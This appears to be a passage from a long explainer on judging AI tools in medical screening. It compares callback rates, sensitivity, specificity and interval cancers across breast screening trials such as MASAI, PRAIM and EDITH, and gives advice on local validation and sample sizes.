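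A false callback also causes anxiety, which may last beyond the all-clear, and could put a woman off returning for her next screen. Skipping that screen would be the more serious harm if it delayed a cancer diagnosis, but this harm is probably small compared with the benefit of finding more cancers now. If one in 20 women with a false callback skipped the next round, 43 of the 10,000 women would miss it at the stroke tool's error rates. At the same prevalence, fewer than one of them would have a cancer for that round to find, while the programme would already have found 12 more cancers in this round. The anxiety, the extra tests and the clinic's time are stronger reasons to avoid false callbacks.

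### Computer-aided detection, from approval to disappointment

An earlier generation of breast screening software looked good in tests but disappointed in practice. In June 1998, the FDA approved R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker. A radiologist first read the mammogram as usual, then switched on the software, which marked suspicious areas for a second look. Developers called this computer-aided detection.

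The FDA (1998) announced that the software had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 in 100 cancers to almost 88. The manufacturer's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms. The announcement gave no figure for false alarms, but an FDA medical officer said at the advisory panel's meeting that the software could mark 31–44% more "potentially positive" mammograms for review than would otherwise be identified, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. This increase could have meant more cancers found, more healthy women called back, or both. A later version had a sensitivity of 98% for tiny calcium deposits and 86% for masses, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA*.

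These sensitivities measure the software's marks, but a mark helps only if it leads the radiologist to a better decision. The software typically put several marks on each mammogram. At about three per mammogram, 10,000 women would have about 30,000 marks, nearly all on healthy tissue. If radiologists wrongly acted on one mark in 100, they would add about 300 false callbacks.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, gave early evidence that software can raise the callback rate while helping radiologists find more cancers. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been classed as negative, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer. With the software's marks, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without them. They also called back 23.9% of the cancer-free cases, up from 16.9%,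 and the callback rate rose for all 19 radiologists.

In this set, where a quarter of the women had cancer, the software added about two false callbacks for each extra cancer found. In the Swedish example, with only 17 missed cancers among 10,000 women, the same changes would find about two more cancers and add about 700 false callbacks. The figure of 700 is probably too high, because radiologists call back far more women in an experiment like this than in practice. Still, the increase in callbacks was a reason to test the software in ordinary screening before adopting it widely.

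Instead, computer-aided detection spread faster than the evidence for it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, up from less than 5% in 2001.

The first large study of its effect in ordinary US practice appeared in 2007. Researchers followed 43 mammography facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, covering 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. Seven facilities introduced the software during that time. The researchers linked the mammograms to cancer registries, counted cancers diagnosed within a year, and compared the seven facilities before and after the change:

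| Seven facilities | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Callback rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| PPV | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The callback rate rose by 3.1 percentage points, or about 310 more women in every 10,000, while the detection rate hardly changed. Sensitivity seemed to improve, but only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The software may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63.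 Neither change was statistically significant.

The researchers estimated that the software led to about 157 more callbacks and 15 more biopsies for each additional cancer found. This estimate seems to assume that the improvement in sensitivity was real. Dividing the rise in callbacks by the rise in the detection rate gives about 600 more callbacks per extra cancer, and the data are also compatible with no extra cancers at all. The difference matters because 157 isn't obviously unacceptable, given that clinicians' choices in Hendrix's survey implied accepting about 260 false alarms per extra cancer. The strongest argument against the software was that nobody could show it found more cancers in return for the false callbacks.

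The seven facilities used early versions of the software and film mammograms, so radiologists might have done better with more practice and newer equipment. A follow-up study, which NEJM Clinician summarises, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres from 1998 to 2006. At centres that adopted the software, the callback rate rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, and specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. The harm was much smaller than in the first study, but sensitivity did not change, so there was still no sign of the promised benefit.

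A third study, published in 2015, looked only at digital mammograms. It included 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women at 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009, and compared those that radiologists read with the software with those they read without it:

| Measure | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
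| Callback rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 examinations | 1.2 | 0.9 |

By this time the software no longer increased callbacks, but it still didn't improve detection. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. The difference was barely statistically significant and came from a subgroup, so it may be due to chance. But the software could plausibly have lowered sensitivity, because in an earlier experiment radiologists were less likely to judge a visible mass abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. The researchers estimated that computer-aided detection cost more than $400 million a year in the United States.

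The callback rate would have been the earliest warning. By the usual standards, about 1,700 mammograms read with the software and 1,700 without it would be enough to detect a rise from 10.1% to 13.2%, if the radiologists and the women were similar in both groups. But in the 2015 study, callbacks and specificity both looked fine, and only a comparison of the cancers that radiologists found with and without the software could have shown that it wasn't helping. The measures used to promote the software, the share of cancers it marked and the gain in detection in the manufacturer's studies, could reveal neither the rise in callbacks nor the failure to help radiologists find more cancers.

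The same software may still have been useful in another role. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial published in 2008 by British researchers, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers. The US studies tested whether the software improved a single reader's work, while the British trial tested whether it could replace a second reader. A tool that doesn't improve detection may still be worth having if it lets fewer people do the same job without raising callbacks too much.

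### Does stressing specificity tolerate missed cancers?

A patient might reasonably object that a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary callback, so a programme shouldn't choose a tool for its specificity. The figures give this objection some support. Moving from the Swedish readers' results to the stroke tool's error rates added 59 false callbacks for each extra cancer detected. The clinicians in Hendrix's survey implicitly accepted about 260, and Hendrix's simulation gave 270 or more. By either ratio, the programme that calls back 9.2% of women is better.

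Specificity should therefore never be the only measure. A better rule is to prefer a tool with higher specificity if it finds at least as many cancers. If it finds fewer, the choice should depend on a stated number of unnecessary callbacks that must be avoided for each additional cancer missed.

Specificity also protects women who have cancer, because they share a clinic with the healthy women who are called back. Suppose the clinic can promptly assess 300 of the 10,000 women. The Swedish readers call back 199, including 50 with cancer, and the clinic can see them all. At the stroke tool's error rates, the clinic would have 916 women to assess, 62 of them with cancer. If it sees them in no particular order, the first 300 will include only about 20 of the 62, and the other 42 will have to wait. Seeing the women with the most suspicious mammograms first would help, but if the clinic can't expand,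 a tool with lower specificity may delay more diagnoses than it brings forward.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. NHS England acknowledges that screening leads some women to be treated for slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. A tool can raise the detection rate mainly by finding more DCIS, as computer-aided detection may have done. An extra case of DCIS justifies fewer false callbacks than an extra invasive cancer, so a programme should report the two separately.

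### Why sensitivity takes years to measure

A programme can measure its callback rate, detection rate and PPV within weeks, but missed cancers can take years to be discovered. Sensitivity calculated in those first weeks would be 100%, because the programme wouldn't yet have counted any missed cancers.

This problem barely affects specificity. In the Swedish example, wrongly counting the 17 women with missed cancers as healthy changes specificity by less than 0.01 percentage points. A programme can therefore measure specificity well almost immediately, which is a practical reason to watch it closely, though not a reason to think it matters more.

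To measure sensitivity, a programme has to find out who develops cancer after a negative screen. This usually means linking its records to a cancer registry, since women may go to a different hospital for their diagnosis. Onega and colleagues ended their study in 2018 partly because some US registries take up to three years to complete their records. They also note that another large US database, the National Mammography Database, has no such links, so it can't be used to calculate sensitivity or specificity.

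Missed cancers are also rare, so measuring how often they occur takes a large study. Radiologists reading 3D mammograms missed 0.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations. At that rate, a study would need about 125,000 examinations to include 100 missed cancers. The 2007 study estimated that it would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software, to reliably measure the software's effect on sensitivity.

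The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. The US figure of 87.4% is based on cancers diagnosed within a year of the screen. The Swedish figure of 73.8% also includes cancers that appeared later, up to the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Some of these later cancers were probably too small to see at the time of the screen, or hadn't yet formed, so the Swedish readers didn't necessarily miss more visible cancers than American radiologists do. A supplier could also make a tool look more sensitive by following women for a shorter time.

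## What the breast screening trials measured and found

Missed cancers take years to appear, so most studies of screening software report only callbacks and the cancers found at screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers also followed the women to count missed cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with software. The software sent the mammograms with the highest risk score to two radiologists and all others to one, and it marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

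### MASAI's results

For most women in the software group, the software replaced the second reader, so the main danger was that screening would miss more cancers. Gommers and colleagues therefore made the interval cancer rate the primary outcome, meaning the main result that researchers commit to in advance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, had already reported the callbacks, cancers found and workload. Together, the two papers give these results:

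| | With the software | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| PPV of a callback | 30% | 26% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

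Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, with only 7 more false callbacks and 44% fewer readings. Older computer-aided detection had added at least 157 callbacks for each extra cancer found. Specificity was the same in both groups, so looking at it alone would have missed both the extra cancers found and the drop in readings.

### Why "12% fewer interval cancers" overstates the result

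MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers choose in advance. The margin was 20%, so the software would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software narrowly passed.

The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the software had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time.

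Much of the publicity left out this uncertainty. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers and gave the two counts, but no confidence interval. ecancer wrote that the software "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which presents an uncertain difference as an established effect. Allegretto also reported a 12% reduction in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, although that headline suggests an increase. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, however, called the reduction nonsignificant.

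By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to detect a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. The university also highlighted the smaller numbers of invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers. The biggest difference was in the more aggressive subtypes, with 43 cancers against 59. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

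MASAI still showed that a programme can cut its radiologists' reading by 44% and find more cancers at screening, and that a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers is unlikely. Whether a 20% margin is strict enough is a matter of judgement. It would allow about 350 more interval cancers in a programme that screens a million women. A hospital might reasonably refuse that risk if it has plenty of radiologists, but accept it if it can't find a second reader.

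### Why sensitivity rose more than interval cancers fell

The rise in sensitivity, unlike the fall in interval cancers, was statistically significant. It would be easy to conclude that the software must have prevented interval cancers after all, but the calculation doesn't support that. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

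with the software, 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%; with two readers, 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the software group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. If the software had found the same 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen by about two-thirds as much, to 338/431, or 78%.

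The problem is even clearer for in situ cancers, such as DCIS. Screening with the software found 68 of them, against 45 with two readers, but sensitivity for in situ cancers didn't rise. These cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few of those that readers miss ever appear as interval cancers, which is why sensitivity was already above 90% with two readers.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 65 additional diagnoses. Some are probably cancers that the two readers missed and that the next screening round would find. Others may be overdiagnoses.

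### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman if left undetected. Some cancers grow so slowly that she would die of something else first, and some never grow at all. She gains nothing from the diagnosis but may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry. A biopsy can rule out cancer after a false callback, but it can't reveal overdiagnosis because the cancer is real.

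Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly all the cancers they find and never see what would have happened without treatment. Researchers can only estimate the number by comparing groups. Suppose both MASAI groups have the same kind of screening from now on. If all 65 additional diagnoses were of cancers that would have been found later anyway, doctors should find about 65 more cancers in later rounds in the group that had two readers, making the totals about equal. Any gap that remains after many years is overdiagnosis.

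Until then, the types of cancer found give some indication of whether the extra detections reflect benefit or overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues report 53 more invasive cancers with the software, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Twenty-one were of subtypes other than luminal A, which usually grows slowly. Of the 23 additional in situ cancers, 12 were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The European position paper concludes that the small, node-negative cancers suggest benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That inference is weak, because both early detection and overdiagnosis would increase the number of small, node-negative cancers found. The high-grade and faster-growing cancers are better evidence of benefit, but they account for fewer than half of the extra cancers.

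### PRAIM: cancers found and callbacks in ordinary practice

The German PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but used measures that were available sooner. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged mammograms as normal when it was confident that they showed no cancer. Its safety net alerted a radiologist who had just classed a highly suspicious mammogram as clear.

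The two primary outcomes were the cancer detection rate and the callback rate, each with a non-inferiority margin of 10%. After statistical adjustment, the results were:

| Per 1,000 women | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Invasive cancers of the highest grade | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Women called back | 37.4 | 38.3 |

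The detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (5.7% to 30.8%). But more than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, compared with under a third of the extra in situ and invasive cancers in MASAI. The increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance, and radiologists using the software found fewer of the highest-grade invasive cancers. This breakdown raises a serious possibility of overdiagnosis, which a programme would miss if it judged success by the total alone. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to follow the women for two to three years to count interval cancers.

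Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram, so the study was not randomised. Some used it mainly for mammograms it had already tagged as normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the harder ones. As a result, the comparison group had more cancers, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, given the radiologists involved and the software's tag.

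The callback result depends heavily on this adjustment. In the raw data, radiologists called back 44.5 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it, so the adjustment turned a large increase into a small decrease. The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, looking for an effect on cancer detection where none should exist, and found almost none. But the interval around that estimate ran from about −10% to +12%, so the analysis doesn't rule out some bias.

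The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 callbacks and 204 cancer diagnoses. There were fewer than two false callbacks per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Only 30% of these 204 cancers were DCIS, so the safety net alone can't explain why DCIS made up so much of the adjusted increase.

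### ScreenTrustCAD and the limits of a paired design

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, compared several ways of reading the same mammograms instead of comparing different groups of women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists and the software assessed each mammogram independently, and the radiologists did not know the software's result. A suspicious result from the software was enough to send the mammogram to a consensus discussion. The methods compared included two radiologists, one radiologist plus the software, and all three together.

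Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (0% to 9%) and made 4% fewer callbacks (3% to 6%). These intervals are narrow because each woman serves as her own comparison.

A paired design, however, can't measure a separate interval cancer rate for each reading method. If only the second radiologist spotted a cancer, the woman was still diagnosed, so nobody can know whether the cancer would otherwise have appeared before her next screen, been found at that screen, or never harmed her. A paired study is a good way to measure callbacks and cancers found, but a programme planning to remove the second reader also needs a trial like MASAI.

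Adding software as a third reader requires different evidence. Eisemann and colleagues cite a study by Ng and colleagues in which the added software found additional cancers, most of them aggressive. Since both human readers remain, the main questions are how many extra callbacks the software causes and whether the extra cancers are worth finding.

### What EDITH will measure

The UK has now started a larger trial, EDITH. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported its launch on 23 November. The trial will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a planned 660,000 participants at about 30 screening centres.

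On each clinic day, a centre will use one of three methods, chosen at random. The first is the usual double reading. In the second, software replaces the second reader. In the third, software scores the mammogram before anyone reads it, as in MASAI, and the score determines whether one or two people read it. Mammograms with very high scores always go to arbitration. At least one person reads every mammogram under all three methods.

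EDITH has two primary outcomes, and each has its own test:

- **Cancer detection rate:** the researchers regard one more cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement.
- **Callback rate:** the software passes if it adds no more than two callbacks per 1,000 women. Patient representatives helped to set this limit.

The callback limit is very strict. Software that found one more cancer per 1,000 women but added three callbacks would fail it, even though one of the three would be the woman with cancer and only two would be false callbacks. The clinicians in Hendrix's survey implicitly accepted about 260 false callbacks for each extra cancer found. Combining cancer detection and callbacks in a single measure, such as net benefit, would avoid this problem.

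The detection target may also be hard to prove. According to the registry entry, the researchers chose it to match the difference in MASAI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 in that trial's interim analysis of 80,033 women. The final difference was larger, at 1.4 per 1,000, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, so MASAI's result would not have been enough if EDITH has to show that the true difference is at least 1.

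The researchers will report these outcomes before they have counted the interval cancers. A later analysis will cover interval cancers over three years and the cancers found at the next screen, which should help separate early detection from overdiagnosis. With about 220,000 women in each group, the trial could reliably detect a fall of about a fifth in interval cancers if they occurred at Swedish rates. England's longer gap between screens should produce more interval cancers, so a somewhat smaller fall might be detectable.

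EDITH will also record how often the software fails. If it can't read a woman's mammograms, for example because she has breast implants, two people will read them instead, but the trial will still count her in the group to which she was assigned. The result will therefore reflect the service a screening programme would get, including these failures.

The main measures differ because the studies compare different ways of reading:

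| Study | Role of the software | Comparison | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chooses one or two readers and marks findings | Randomised groups | Interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Tags normal mammograms and provides a safety net | Radiologists choose whether to use it | Cancer detection rate and callback rate |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces a reader or adds a third | Same women, several reading methods | Cancers found and callbacks |
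| EDITH | Replaces the second reader, or chooses one or two readers | Randomised clinic days | Cancer detection rate and callback rate; interval cancers later |

### How well interval cancers stand in for deaths

Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but none of these studies uses deaths as its main measure. Deaths are much rarer than cancers and can come many years after diagnosis, by which time the software would be out of date.

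The interval cancer rate is a better substitute than the number of cancers found. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and are serious enough to come to a doctor's attention. Overdiagnosis can't lower the interval cancer rate, because finding a harmless cancer doesn't prevent a harmful one from appearing.

But many interval cancers have little to do with how well anyone read the mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and they could see no sign of cancer in 82 (69%). If the same share applied to MASAI, two readers would have overlooked visible signs in only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers. Better reading of visible signs could reduce the total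 by less than a third, so a modest fall in interval cancers might represent a large improvement in reading.

Software can also get better at finding cancers at screening without getting better at finding those that become interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared, on Norwegian mammograms, two versions of the software that MASAI used. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. A supplier who tested the update only on screen-detected cancers would report an improvement, but the update might not prevent any more interval cancers.

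Even a real fall in interval cancers may not save many lives. MASAI's best estimate is 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or 210 fewer per million. If finding each of these cancers at screening lowered the woman's chance of dying from it by 10 percentage points, screening a million women this way would prevent 21 deaths. The true benefit could be higher or lower, since some women would survive either way and some would die despite the earlier diagnosis.

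The interval cancer rate also leaves out advanced cancers found at the next screen. It excludes a missed cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes by then, although that miss is just as serious. It helps to count all advanced cancers, however they are found. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) reports a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers. Finding more early cancers therefore does not prove that fewer women will have advanced ones.

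### Choosing women for an MRI scan

ScreenTrustMRI used an outcome that addresses some of these gaps. This Swedish trial used software to identify women who might have cancer despite a normal mammogram. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software scored the mammograms of 59,810 women whom screening had cleared and classed 4,555 (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, in which one group was offered an MRI scan and the other continued with mammograms alone.

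The primary outcome in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) is "early detection failure", which means that within 27 months a woman has an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that has reached the lymph nodes. An earlier paper on the trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, called the same outcome "advanced breast cancer". The new name is more accurate because the outcome includes small interval cancers that have not spread.

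The failure rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without the MRI offer and 4.8 with it, or one failure avoided for about every 47 women offered a scan. Among women the software classed as low-risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000. Even if MRI worked equally well for them, it would take more than 400 offers to avoid one failure. Specificity and callback rate would be poor measures of this tool, because a high score leads to an MRI scan and not to a callback. The relevant measure is the number of failures each scan prevents.

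If the women who joined the trial are typical of the whole high-risk group, that group would have had about 120 failures without MRI, and the much larger low-risk group would have had about 160. More than half of the failures would therefore be among women who are not offered MRI because the software rates them as low-risk. A programme could lower the threshold to offer MRI to more of them, but each further scan would prevent fewer failures.

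The trial was small, and the two rates correspond to only about 17 and 3 failures. A fivefold reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The outcome measure also somewhat favours MRI. A 10 mm invasive cancer counts as a failure if it causes symptoms after a year, but not if MRI finds it earlier, even if the woman's prognosis is the same. The measure also leaves out overdiagnosis and false alarms from the scans. Gudmundsson notes that the effect on deaths and the cost-effectiveness are still unknown, and that the software is not yet approved for clinical use.

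### Leaving mammograms unread

An evaluation of software that rules out mammograms has to weigh the extra cancers missed against the false callbacks and work avoided. Researchers usually simulate the software's use on old mammograms by changing the radiologists' original decision to "clear" wherever the software would have ruled the mammogram out. This change can't raise sensitivity or lower specificity, so higher specificity is almost guaranteed and doesn't show that the software is useful.

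Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, most of whom worked at the FDA, resolved this with an exchange rate between false callbacks and cancers found. They used an earlier estimate of 162 for US radiologists. It assumes that experienced radiologists already call back the right number of women, so that the last few callbacks they make reveal how they weigh the two errors. For European double reading, Fan and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate a rate of 111. Their score for each way of reading is

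sensitivity − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)/(prevalence × exchange rate).

This is net benefit divided by prevalence. Fan and colleagues applied it to a published simulation with 26,540 US mammograms, 0.7% of which showed cancer. The counts below are per 10,000 mammograms:

| Share left unread | Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra cancers missed | False callbacks avoided | False callbacks avoided per extra miss |
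|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 93.5% | – | – | – |
| 19% | 90.1% | 94.2% | 0.35 | 70 | 199 |
| 30% | 88.0% | 94.8% | 1.8 | 129 | 71 |
| 50% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 5.5 | 248 | 45 |
| 70% | 75.9% | 97.3% | 10.3 | 377 | 37 |

Only the 19% setting avoided more than 162 false callbacks for each extra cancer missed. It raised the score from 0.850 to 0.851, far too little to be statistically significant. The simulation included only about 186 cancers. The fall in sensitivity at that setting came from one missed cancer, and a second would have turned the gain into a loss.

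In a Norwegian dataset of 122,969 mammograms, all three settings, which left 30%, 50% or 70% of mammograms unread, scored worse than ordinary double reading. After counting the avoided callbacks as a benefit, the net loss was equivalent to about 0.9 cancers per 10,000 mammograms at 30%, 1.7 at 50% and 6.2 at 70%.

PRAIM's data support the same conclusion, although its researchers present a more favourable picture. They calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, with 15% fewer callbacks. But the safety net accounts for much of that gain, and a programme could use it while still reading every mammogram. The fairer comparison is between reading and not reading the tagged mammograms. In the software group, radiologists called back 1,905 women whose mammograms had been tagged as normal and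 found 20 cancers. Leaving those mammograms unread would have avoided about 94 false callbacks per missed cancer, which is below Fan and colleagues' European rate of 111.

None of these calculations includes the value of radiologists' time. Leaving 30% of mammograms unread in a double-reading programme saves 6,000 readings per 10,000 women, and Fan and colleagues suggest that this might justify a small loss. Patients could even benefit if radiologists used the time to shorten the wait for assessment. Radiologists might also read the remaining mammograms differently, knowing that a larger share of them show cancer, so the simulations may underestimate the benefit. But the exchange rates assume that current callback decisions are right, and the higher rate implied by Hendrix's survey would make ruling out look worse.

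Newer software may also change the answer. In the Norwegian simulation, leaving 70% of mammograms unread would have missed about 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found. In the more recent Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss, which used 3D mammograms, the software missed 2.7% for a similar reduction in reading. If it avoided as many callbacks as the older software, it would spare about 120 women a false callback for each cancer missed. That is close to break-even at the European rate, even before counting the time saved.

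## Testing the chosen measures locally and monitoring them in use

A trial tests one version of the software, with particular staff and patients. A hospital that buys the software later may have different scanners, sicker patients or busier staff, so it should run its own test before relying on the software and keep measuring performance afterwards.

### Setting the test before seeing the results

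Before anyone looks at local data, a hospital should write down its primary measure, its decision threshold and the result it would accept. If staff try 20 thresholds and keep the one that looks best, part of its apparent advantage will be due to chance, and it will probably perform worse on later patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise setting thresholds by asking clinicians and patient groups about the benefits and harms of the decision. Hospitals can do this before the tool scores any patients.

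The plan also has to define the condition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared the same scores, from 198,494 visits to nine US hospitals, with three standard definitions:

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
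|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A supplier who could choose the definition afterwards would be tempted to quote 0.94.

This was a silent test, in which the software scored patients every 15 minutes but clinicians never saw the scores. A silent test lets a hospital measure a tool's sensitivity and count its alerts without risk to patients, although it can't show how staff will respond to the alerts.

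### Which patients to include

The test should include every eligible patient over a set period. Developers often use enriched test sets instead, adding positive cases so that they need fewer scans. This inflates the PPV, as in the earlier LVO example, but a hospital can correct this by recalculating the PPV at its own prevalence.

An unusual mix of patients is much harder to correct for, because it changes sensitivity and specificity too. Suppose a stroke tool has a specificity of 97% on clean scans, but only 80% on scans with old strokes, metal implants or blurring from movement. If the test set contains only clean scans and a third of the hospital's scans have one of these features, the tool's specificity at the hospital will be about 91%, with nearly three times as many false alarms as expected from the test.

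Testing a tool on consecutive patients can still overstate its accuracy if the diagnosis was never in doubt for many of them. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all visits, but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. A hospital that wants help with admitted patients should judge the tool by its AUC in that group.

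If cases are too rare to wait for, a hospital can take every case from several years of its archive and a random sample of everyone else. It should not pick cases by hand, because people tend to remember the obvious ones.

### How many cases are enough

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people with the condition, however many others the test includes. If a tool flags a share Se of n cases, the simplest 95% confidence interval is

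Se ± 1.96 × √(Se × (1 − Se)/n).

At a sensitivity of 92%, this gives a margin of 7.5 percentage points with 50 cases and 3.8 with 200, so four times as many cases halve the margin. The simple formula is unreliable when sensitivity is close to 100%, so the intervals below use a better one, Wilson's:

| | 50 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the tool flags | 46 | 184 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 92% |
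| 95% confidence interval | 81% to 97% | 87% to 95% |
| Angiograms needed, if 12.5% show an LVO | 400 | 1,600 |
| Women needed, at 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 | about 7,500 | about 30,000 |

Suppose the hospital will accept the tool only if the whole interval for sensitivity lies above 85%. If the true sensitivity is 92%, the tool has a 23% chance of passing with 50 cases and about an 88% chance with 200. With 50 cases, the hospital would therefore usually reject a good tool. If it ignored the interval and looked only at the measured sensitivity, it would risk accepting a bad one.

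A common rule of thumb, from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), is to include at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the measure being estimated. Calibration, for example, needs a lot of data. Riley's team simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated Covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the risk estimated from the test data ranged from about zero to 30%, purely by chance.

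These intervals treat the model as fixed, which is reasonable for a finished product. But some hospitals retrain a model on their own patients, and a different sample of patients would have produced a different model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) shows how to include this uncertainty. In its case study, this uncertainty made up 12% of the total variance for the Brier score but 78% for one measure of calibration. Testing on more patients would do little to reduce the uncertainty in that calibration measure.

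### Results by subgroup and scanner

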